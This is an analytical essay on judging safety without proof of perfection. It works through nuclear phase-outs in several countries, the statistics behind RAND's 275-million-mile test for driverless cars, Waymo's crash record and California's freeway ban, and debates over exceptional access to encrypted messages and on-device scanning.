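Germany was due to close its last three reactors at the end of 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut off most of its gas supply to Germany, the government kept them running over the winter and closed them on 15 April 2023. In January 2026 the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake, but he did not propose to reverse it.

Belgium's parliament voted in May 2025 to repeal a 2003 law that required a complete nuclear phase-out and banned new reactors. Older reactors still closed that year, but two newer ones have permission to run until 2035. In August 2025 the Swiss government proposed lifting the ban on new reactors that voters had approved in 2017. Spain still planned to close all its reactors by 2035, though in October 2025 the owners of the first plant due to close, Almaraz, asked to run it until 2030.

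Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later, about three-quarters of those voting in a referendum supported restarting it if regulators found it safe, but the proposal failed because too few people voted. In Japan, regulators have let reactors restart one at a time after checking them against stricter rules for earthquakes and floods. In January 2026, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa on the opposite coast.

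Japan could restart its idle reactors because its utilities had kept them in working order. German operators began dismantling theirs, and in October 2025 they blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

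## Driverless cars: perfection or better than human drivers

Road deaths, unlike reactor accidents, are common enough for their rate to be measured precisely. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. The obvious test for driverless cars is whether their death rate is lower. A stricter test would have governments keep them off the road until they cause no serious crashes.

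### Who asks for perfection

People who describe the demand for perfect driverless cars usually disagree with it. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), some people think driverless cars need to be nearly perfect before anyone may sell them. Mark Rosekind, then the chief US road safety regulator, warned in 2016 that anyone waiting for perfection would wait "a very, very long time". Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that Americans had expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

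Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, comes closer to making the demand himself. In Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), he says that passengers expect the cars to work perfectly and shouldn't. But he also says that companies that want to expand must make their cars "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. If that means ten times safer, such cars would still kill about 3,300 people a year if they did all the driving in America.

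If we demand that driverless cars have no serious crashes, we ignore the human drivers most passengers would use instead, just as we would ignore the stairs if we banned lifts for being imperfect. A standard of "better than human drivers" takes that alternative into account, but it is hard to check whether a driverless car meets it.

### Where 275 million miles comes from

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND paper by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. It begins with the simplest case, a test in which nobody dies.

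Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. If the miles are independent of each other, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)^*n*. For a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers, *F* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The testers want a distance so long that such a car would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering it without killing anyone:

(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05

When *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, so taking logarithms gives

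*n* = −ln(0.05) / *F* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The 3/*n* rule, which gave the limits for lifts and German reactors, rounds the 2.996 to 3. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. By the same reasoning, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles if one person died, and about 580 million if two did. Cars that are safer than human drivers but imperfect could also fail the test. Cars that kill half as often as human drivers have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and cars that are ten times safer have a 74 per cent chance.

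Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to go to measure their own death rate accurately, or to show that it is 20 per cent lower than the human one. Their answers, in miles, were:

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
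| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars are 20 per cent better and that the testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The hundred test cars would need to drive for about five centuries to meet that standard for deaths.

### Why the proof has to come after the cars

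By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years, or half of 1 per cent of the minimum needed for statistical proof about deaths. Only a large fleet in daily use can cover hundreds of millions of miles in a reasonable time. A law that required such proof before deployment would therefore be a total ban in practice, even though the cars would only have to be as safe as human drivers.

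Test cars also usually carried a trained person who could take over, which made it harder to tell what a car would have done by itself. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". They recommended simulations, tests of particular situations and pilot studies, but accepted that some uncertainty would remain. They also wanted regulators to plan from the start to revise their rules as data came in.

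Starting with a small fleet limits the harm if a regulator misjudges its safety. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles. If a regulator unknowingly admitted a fleet twice as deadly, the fleet would cause about six over the same distance. The three extra deaths would be terrible for the families, but far fewer than if the same cars had replaced every American driver before anyone discovered the danger.

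Several engineers have questioned the calculation. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argued that testers should count crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will protect people in a driverless car just as they do now. He put the requirement at about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year. That makes testing practical, but it assumes that crashes are as likely to be deadly with a computer driving as with a person. A driverless car could avoid nearly every minor crash and still, on rare occasions, fail to see a lorry. The million miles also have to be free of crashes, and Google's cars had already had 11, most of them minor.

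In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the paper left out two earlier studies that had reached the same conclusion in aerospace. He also noted that its method is not Bayesian. A Bayesian calculation would start from a prior opinion about the death rate and revise it as the miles add up. Ladkin expected this to give similar results, and someone who starts by treating all death rates as equally likely gets exactly 275 million miles. Someone with strong favourable evidence from simulations could accept fewer miles, but would then be relying on the simulations. Another engineer on the list, Phil Koopman, called the paper dated, and Ladkin replied that neither its questions nor its answers were dated.

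A harder problem is that the formula assumes an unchanging car and a fixed benchmark. Developers keep updating their software, and strictly speaking each new version starts again from zero miles. The human benchmark changes too, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got safer.

### What waiting would cost

Even if safety can't be proved beforehand, a government might prefer to wait for cars that seem nearly perfect. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) estimated how many people would die in the meantime. They compared a policy that admits driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. For each policy, they modelled total road deaths over the following decades under 500 sets of assumptions about how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars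 improve, how much people drive, and how safe ordinary cars become.

RAND describes two possible futures for driverless cars. In one, they go on sale in 2020, 10 per cent safer than human drivers. They are 90 per cent safer by 2035, make up 80 per cent of travel by 2060, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, the law keeps them off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more and adopt them faster, but the cars still don't reach 80 per cent of travel until 2070, and they save 580,000 lives by then. Waiting therefore leads to about 520,000 more deaths. If the law required literal perfection, the cars would never go on sale, and none of the 1.1 million lives would be saved.

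The researchers found that the permissive policy saved more lives over the long term under every combination of conditions they tried. It also saved more lives in the short term in "nearly all conditions", according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

Very little of the benefit comes from the first cars. If 40,000 people a year die on the roads, cars that are 10 per cent safer and do a tenth of the driving save 400 lives a year. Cars that are 90 per cent safer and do 80 per cent of the driving save 28,800. Admitting the cars early saves lives mainly by helping them reach that second stage sooner, so the result depends on two assumptions. One is that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If developers could learn as much from simulations and supervised tests, waiting would cause fewer additional deaths.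 The other is that people take decades to replace their cars, so admitting driverless cars later also delays their widespread use. That seems reasonable for cars that people own, but it may not hold for taxi fleets, which a company can expand in a few years.

The model also treats the cars' safety as known. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that driverless cars cause 10 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles of driving, so no regulator could tell when the permissive policy's condition was met. RAND acknowledges this gap. Large improvements are much easier to detect. For injuries, the same formula requires about 720 million miles to detect a 10 per cent improvement but only about 16 million to detect a 50 per cent one. Requiring driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers may therefore be more practical than requiring them to be slightly safer.

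Kalra's other reason for a higher standard was that a bad crash could set off a backlash that halted the whole industry, so she thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Two developers shut down their programmes after such crashes, though other companies carried on. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

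Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company when the study came out, and had earlier worked on Google's cars. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now carries passengers in driverless cars. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They drive about 50 million more miles every three months, so they can cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in roughly 16 months.

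Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas. The rates are per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

By these figures, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and Waymo's cars had three. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, saying it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The count is at most three, excluding any crash for which Waymo has not been able to obtain a police report. It is at least one, because in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the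 others.

Waymo is right that these numbers are too small. In the four cities where its cars ran between 2021 and 2024, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets. (This is higher than 1.09 partly because a crash between two cars is counted twice.) At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would still have a 15 per cent chance of being in three or fewer, and a 6 per cent chance of being in two or fewer. So ten years after Kalra and Paddock's paper, the evidence on injuries is very strong, but the evidence on deaths alone is only suggestive.

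Other studies support this. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles of driving, which found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo to study insurance claims, which partly reflect who was to blame. Over 25 million miles, injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of recent models.

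The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that federal rules require from every operator of driverless cars. Because those reports include scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, they read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, counting every "maybe" as a yes. Over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

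### How far to trust the figures

All these studies get their mileage figures from Waymo, and most of the crash reports come from the company too. But federal law requires the crash reports, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis. The data on its competitors has a bigger gap, because no national rule makes companies disclose their mileage. Teoh and colleagues could therefore count Cruise's crashes but couldn't calculate a crash rate. The studies support a claim about Waymo's cars, and a government can't assume that another company's are equally safe.

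Reimer objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so its safety record partly reflects versions no longer in use. Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Both points are fair. A long, good record shows that the company's way of checking new versions has worked so far, but it can't rule out a serious fault in the next one.

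The result also depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so someone who never drives in that state may want a car that is safer than a careful driver. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, though not always the cause. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 per cent lower than theirs, but a car only slightly better than average would have a higher rate than theirs.

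The comparison also depends on location. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars spend most of their time, and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. The institute's researchers used police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's crash rate is lower than the human rate by both methods, by 90 per cent on its own and 76 per cent on the institute's. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes.

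Injuries fell partly because some of the cars had nobody inside. In the institute's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by just as much, and its airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car.

Driverless cars also add traffic when they travel empty. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent before it caused more crashes than it prevented. That arithmetic is wrong, and the answer depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. If a Waymo replaces a human-driven trip, it could travel more than five times as far as the human driver would have before it caused more injury crashes. Replacing a bus ride may not reduce crashes, because the Waymo adds a car to the road and the bus still runs.

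### California closes its freeways to Waymo

Waymo's statistics cover only ordinary streets. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into lanes closed for construction. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a June recall report described more than a dozen such incursions. Waymo gradually resumed the rides from late July, after making changes meant to solve the problem.

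On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a section of Route 101 closed for construction near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo tried to pass them, and one officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from using driverless cars on any California freeway. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to both Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits.

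The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), it cited "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present. Waymo answered that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance.

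A regulator doesn't have to wait for a collision before acting. If cars had entered closed lanes 16 times without hitting anyone, the reasoning used in the 275-million-mile calculation would show only that the chance of a collision is probably below about 17 per cent each time, which is not reassuring for workers standing in the road.

Waymo's good average also doesn't answer the department's complaint. The average excludes freeways, so it covers different driving from the complaint, and even an average that included them could hide a serious fault in one situation. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably get it right, but every Waymo runs similar software, and three of them made the same mistake at the same place on the same day.

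The ban also does less harm than the ones RAND studied, because Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets and is allowed to test its cars on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. Most passengers lose some time. Some will take a human-driven car on the freeway instead, and if Waymo's cars are safer there too, the ban will cause some crashes. Nobody can yet say how many, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to measure how safe its cars are there.

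Adkins had warned in July against "overreactions caused by a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive reports, and footage of the Interstate 280 incident did spread widely. But the department acted mainly because of a fault that Waymo had already tried and failed to fix. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as saying that the new incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". The criticism would have been fair if the department had acted on the clip alone, but after a failed repair it is reasonable to make the company show that the next one works.

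The department's public case lacks a base rate for human drivers, which weakens it. People drive into construction zones too, and nobody can say whether Waymo's cars are worse without knowing how often people do it. The department could still reasonably act on a specific fault that the company can fix, just as it would if the brakes on a human-driven model sometimes failed.

The ban will lift once Waymo demonstrates that it has taken "effective corrective action". Potter reports that Waymo must prove its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. These terms don't require perfection, but the department hasn't published a timetable or a figure for how reliable the cars must be. Waymo can meet a standard that allows a low rate of incursions on test drives, but the ban could become permanent if the department treats a single further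 mistake as proof that the cars are unsafe.

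## Encryption: the same argument used by both sides

Traffic cones confused Waymo's cars by accident, but encryption has to withstand people who attack it deliberately and change their methods when one fails. The dispute over encryption is also unusual because both sides base their case on the impossibility of perfect safety. One side wants to ban messaging services whose messages the police can't read, and the other wants to rule out laws that would give the police access to them.

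With ordinary encryption, the company that runs a messaging service can read its users' messages. End-to-end encryption prevents this, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Each phone creates two matching keys, a public one that anyone can use to lock a message and a private one that unlocks it and never leaves the phone. Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage work roughly this way. A court can order the company to hand over any records it keeps of who wrote to whom, but the company can't read the messages.

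Exceptional access is a way for the authorities to read encrypted communications or data, normally with a warrant. A government might require companies to keep a spare key or to let a police officer join a conversation unseen.

### Two arguments of the same shape

After the Charlie Hebdo murders in Paris in January 2015, the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked in a speech whether the country should allow a means of communication that the government could not read even with a warrant, and answered "no, we must not". The starting points for *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) included this speech and a request from FBI director James Comey for a legal "front door" into encrypted systems.

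Cameron starts from the fact that nobody can offer the public messages the authorities can't read without also offering them to terrorists. Cryptographers answer that nobody can build a way in for the authorities and be sure of keeping criminals and foreign spies out, so no law should require one.

Both starting points are true, but each argument needs a bridge premise that is too strong. Cameron's premise would also forbid a private conversation on an empty beach. The premise the cryptographers need would rule out automatic software updates, because anyone who controls a company's update system can put almost any program on its customers' phones. French and Dutch police took over the update server of EncroChat, a messaging service that drug dealers used, and sent out an altered version of the app. Almost no cryptographers want to end updates, which also repair security flaws.

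In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the conclusions of a working group that included former FBI and NSA officials as well as prominent critics of exceptional access. Carnegie's *Encryption Policy Key Takeaways* dismisses two absolute positions as "straw men". One is that people should stop looking for any means of access, and the other, which Cameron had come close to taking, is that the police can't protect the public without access to everything.

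### The case in *Keys Under Doormats*

"Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper by 15 computer scientists and security experts, began with the most obvious design for exceptional access. A messaging app typically encrypts a message with a temporary key, encrypts that key with the recipient's public key, and sends both. To let the authorities in, the app would also encrypt the temporary key with the public key of an escrow agent, a body that holds keys on the authorities' behalf. Police with a warrant could then ask the agent to unlock the message.

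This design conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of making new keys for each exchange and deleting them afterwards. Suppose hackers break into a system on 1 March and the company removes them on 10 March. With forward secrecy, they can read only those ten days of messages. But an escrow agent's private key has to be kept, so hackers who steal it can read any message it unlocks, however old, if they have a copy of the message.

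The spare key also makes forgery possible. Modern systems often use the same temporary key to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Anyone who gets that key from the escrow agent can write messages that seem to come from the original sender. Using separate keys for the two jobs would avoid this, but it would require more computation and create more opportunities for mistakes.

Mistakes are common even in systems simpler than those with exceptional access. A missing check in OpenSSL, software that about two-thirds of websites used for encryption, went unnoticed for two years and left 17 per cent of websites open to data theft. In 1995 a researcher found a flaw in a well-known security protocol that experts had been studying since 1978. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add exceptional access to their products, and it would be hard to test because the police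 would use it secretly.

The escrow agent would also be an attractive target. Owners of very valuable keys normally keep them offline or split them among several people. Abelson and colleagues argue that the police want access too quickly for either precaution to be practical.

Finally, somebody has to decide which governments get access. If Britain can demand it from an American company, China can too, and criminals can get their software from a country that doesn't cooperate.

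None of this proves that secure police access is impossible. The conflict with forward secrecy comes closest, because if the police can unlock last year's messages, somebody must still hold the keys. The other objections rest on engineering experience and the difficulty of verifying that a complicated system has no flaws. Abelson and colleagues call the proposals "unworkable in practice" and ask that, before legislating, governments publish a concrete design that outsiders can examine.

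### Wiretaps that other people used

Phone companies have long had to provide something similar. CALEA, a 1994 American law, requires them to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps, and many other countries have equivalent laws. These systems give some evidence of how well access stays limited to the authorities.

In 2004 and 2005, somebody used the wiretapping feature of a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Vodafone had never bought the feature, which arrived with an upgrade, so it lacked the tools to audit its use. The spying lasted ten months and was discovered only because some text messages failed to arrive. In Italy, insiders at the national phone company appear to have enabled wiretaps on 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. When the US National Security Agency tested switches built to comply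 with wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one.

The most serious known case was discovered in 2024, when American officials found that hackers working for the Chinese state, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. According to the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, the hackers stole call records, accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching. Chinese hackers had already broken into a Google database of surveillance targets, presumably for that reason.

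Salt Typhoon shows that a capable state can reach systems that the law reserves for the authorities, even at large companies with years of experience running them. People often cite it as proof that access for the police becomes access for spies, which overstates it somewhat. The hackers seem to have got in mainly through stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and then reached the wiretap data from inside. They could have stolen call records from a company with no wiretapping system. That December, the cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

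These cases aren't enough to estimate how often wiretapping systems are abused. Hundreds of companies have run such systems for decades, most without any known abuse, but nobody has counted them or knows how many abuses went undetected. Whether an abuse is discovered might depend on something as minor as a few stray text messages.

### "Relative risks"

William Barr, then the US attorney general, argued in a 2019 speech that exceptional access for the police to encrypted data should not have to be perfectly safe. Schneier (2019), in *Attorney General William Barr on Encryption Policy*, quotes him as saying that cybersecurity deals in "relative risks" rather than absolute guarantees. Barr argued that every product has some residual risk, so the question is whether exceptional access makes that risk materially greater. He asked listeners to compare a world in which consumers are protected against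 99 per cent of threats and the police get 80 per cent of the access they want with one in which consumers are protected against 99.5 per cent and the police get no access.

Barr was asking the right question, but his example supports him less than it seems to. Going from 99.5 to 99 per cent protection doubles the number of attacks that succeed. If consumers faced 10 million attacks a year, 100,000 would get through instead of 50,000. His figures were illustrative, and they assume that the number of attacks stays the same after a new way in has been built. Schneier, a cryptographer who helped write *Keys Under Doormats*, welcomed the admission that access weakens security. He objected to Barr's distinction between consumer products and systems that protect nuclear launch codes, since politicians, chief executives and power-station operators use the same phones as everyone else.

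The most careful version of the risk-reduction argument comes from two technical directors at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, Levy and Robinson (2018) point out that security is a matter of degree and that messaging services already compromise on it, for instance to let people who lose their phones or forget their passwords back into their accounts. Levy and Robinson also say that investigators can't expect "100 percent access 100 percent of the time", and they call a master key in government hands "a catastrophically dumb solution".

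Their other principles would allow exceptional access only when there is a legitimate need and legal authority. They would also require investigators to keep up with technology, require openness about how the system works, and rule out any fundamental change in how far users have to trust a company. Someone at the company would have to take part in every request, which would limit how many the government could make.

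Levy and Robinson suggest letting the company silently add a police officer to a chat or call. The company usually runs the directory where each phone looks up the keys to use. If it adds the officer's key, the phones also encrypt a copy of each message for the officer. The company would also suppress the notice that somebody has joined. They compare this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines.

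The proposal avoids some objections to escrow, because it needs no master key and an officer who joins a conversation can't read earlier messages. But Landau (2018), in *Exceptional Access*, praises the six principles and argues that the proposal violates them. A company could add a silent listener only by concealing how its system works or by giving users a false list of who is in the conversation, which changes how far users can trust the company. Adding the listener also complicates the way phones agree on keys, which makes errors more likely.

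As evidence about trust, Landau cites the reaction to a Guardian story from two years earlier, which wrongly reported that WhatsApp contained a backdoor. Some journalists and human rights workers considered switching to less secure services. Experts reassured them by pointing to WhatsApp's published design, which they could not have done if the design had included a secret listener.

Levy and Robinson can reply that a dishonest or hacked company could already add a listener. That was largely true in 2018, but WhatsApp and Apple have since introduced checks that help phones detect a false key. Levy and Robinson's proposal would now require companies to bypass these checks, which also guard against hackers and dishonest employees.

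### Scanning messages on the phone

Another proposal, called device scanning or client-side scanning, leaves the encryption alone and checks messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them. A child-protection organisation turns known illegal images into short numerical fingerprints that stay much the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The phone compares its owner's images with these fingerprints and reports any match. The company may then run a second check and have a person look at the image before telling the police. To find new images, or text in which an adult is grooming a child, the phone needs a machine learning model instead of a list of fingerprints.

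Apple proposed the first detailed design for device scanning in August 2021 and dropped it the following year. Soon after the announcement, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), many of whom had also worked on the 2015 paper, argued against the whole approach in *Bugs in our Pockets*. They describe device scanning as wiretapping everyone without a warrant, and argue that encryption is of little use if software has already searched the message.

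They also object that scanning would be easy to extend to other material. The public can't inspect the images behind the list, because possessing them is a crime, so users couldn't tell whether a government had added a photograph of a protest. From 2009, the Chinese government required new computers to come with Green Dam, software that was supposed to filter out pornography. It also reported mentions of Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, and had a flaw that let any website take over the user's computer.

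Companies have used similar lists on their own servers for years, and it is reasonable to doubt that every government would abuse them. But a scanner on the phone could also search files that the owner never sends to anyone. A change in policy or a software update would be enough to turn a narrow search into a general one.

### Ten million false alarms

Suppose people send 10 billion messages, and 10,000 of them, or one in a million, are illegal. A scanner catches 90 per cent of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the legal ones. It would flag 9,000 illegal messages and about 10 million legal ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged messages would be illegal.

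The scanner is fairly accurate, but illegal messages are so rare that even a small error rate among the legal ones produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. Catching every illegal message would produce only 1,000 correct flags, alongside 10 million wrong ones. If the 10 billion messages were one day's traffic, 15,000 moderators, the number Facebook employed at the time of *Bugs in Our Pockets*, would each have to check more than 660 flags that day, and most would find no real cases.

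It helps much more to flag fewer legal messages by mistake, or to scan only people whom the police already have reason to suspect, than to catch a larger share of illegal messages. The last row of the table assumes that one in 100 of the suspects' messages is illegal.

| What the scanner does | Messages scanned | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 10 billion | 9,000 | 10 million | 0.09% |
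| Wrongly flags 1 in a million | 10 billion | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| Wrongly flags 3 in 100 million | 10 billion | 9,000 | 300 | 97% |
| Wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, but scans only suspects | 1 million | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

Systems that look for known images can come close to the third row. When Apple ran its matching software on 100 million legal photographs, it got three false matches. An innocent picture rarely has the same fingerprint as one on a fixed list. A model that looks for new images has to classify what a picture shows, and may flag a parent's photograph of a child in the bath as abuse. Grooming is even harder to detect, since much of it reads like ordinary friendly conversation.

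Apple also planned to wait for about 30 matches before anyone looked at an account. Even if one photograph in a million matched by mistake, someone with 10,000 photographs would have 0.01 false matches on average. If false matches were independent of each other, 30 of them would be practically impossible. They might not be independent, because people take many nearly identical pictures of the same scene.

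These systems are accurate because they look only for images that somebody has already put on the list. They therefore miss newly made material, which may show a child the police could still rescue.

### When the attacker adapts

Apple tested its software on photographs that nobody had designed to fool it. Once a scanner is on people's phones, they can take it apart and experiment. Programmers took about two weeks to reconstruct an early version of Apple's matching software from its phones. Within 48 hours of the reconstruction's publication, others had made harmless images whose fingerprints matched those of different pictures. Someone could use that method to get an innocent person reported by sending them 30 such images, enough to reach the threshold for a report.

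People can also alter illegal images so that a scanner misses them. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid 99.9 per cent of the images they tried from fingerprint matching with barely visible changes. A scanner that catches 90 per cent of illegal images today might therefore catch hardly any from people who make such changes.

Giving the police a way in would still have some use, because many criminals are careless. When a reader said criminals would avoid products with such access, Schneier replied that most people, good and bad, use "the easy defaults". Levy and Robinson don't expect criminals to move to other products en masse either. The police would catch careless criminals more often than dangerous professionals.

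Base rates worked for lifts because next year's cables will wear out in much the same way as last year's. A record of break-ins, however, depends on what attackers knew and wanted at the time. Ten years without one may mean that a system is strong, or that nobody has yet tried hard to get in. The 3/*n* rule fails here because a million days without a break-in are not a million independent tests of the system.

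Building a shared way in also gives attackers a reason to try harder. Suppose the contents of a phone are worth $10 to a criminal, and trying to find a way in costs $1 million, far too much to spend on one phone. If a single flaw opens 100 million phones, finding it is worth $1 billion, so the attempt is profitable on average even with a 1 per cent chance of success. One flaw can then expose everyone before anyone can learn from the first victim, which is also a problem with internet voting.

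Users of an encrypted service are already exposed to the same flaws, so this can't show that exceptional access is the only danger. But it means the added risk is probably greater than the record of similar systems suggests.

### What the European Union is negotiating

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that could have led to the scanning of encrypted messages. Critics call it Chat Control. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content. A temporary law lets companies scan other messages until 3 April 2028.

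The remaining dispute is about permanent rules for those other messages. At least nine governments want to let companies search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, with approval in advance. Those two restrictions correspond to the third and fourth rows of the table, and either would greatly reduce the false alarms. The governments' version would also allow the kinds of scanning most prone to false alarms, though a company could still have people check the results.

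*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that a sixth round of talks in late September produced no agreement on scanning private chats. The governments' ambassadors had a new negotiating mandate on their agenda for 2 December, and the next round is scheduled for 8 December. Breyer, who campaigns against the proposal, says in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Supporters include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of abuse images and considers matching known images effective and protective of privacy.

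### What Britain wants from Apple

Britain has gone further. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys to most of a user's iCloud data, including backups and photos, only on that user's own devices. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from Britain after receiving a secret government order called a technical capability notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that a court that hears national security cases confirmed the notice's existence on 19 November 2026. Until then, the government had refused to do so. The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

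The details of the UK government's notices to Apple remain secret, but according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the government reportedly withdrew one notice and issued another that is believed to apply only to Britain. New British users still can't turn on Apple's Advanced Data Protection, and existing users will eventually have to turn it off. For British users, the notice has worked like a partial ban, although no law prohibits the feature by name.

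The government says it only wants Apple to keep an ability that the company has used for years to help the police. It argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different. But the police can search one house without weakening the locks on all the others, whereas Apple can keep this ability only by holding keys for every British account. The government's better argument is that Apple already holds such keys for everyone who hasn't turned on the feature, apparently without any being stolen. This shows that a company can protect the keys for a long time, but it doesn't justify forbidding customers to choose stronger protection.

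### Which premises hold

Cameron was right that nobody can keep encryption from terrorists, and a ban would not change that. Anyone can download free encryption software and run it without relying on a company that a government could regulate. A ban would mainly affect people who use whatever is on their phones, including many criminals and nearly everyone else. To justify a ban, officials have to show that the crimes it would solve outweigh the attacks it would make possible.

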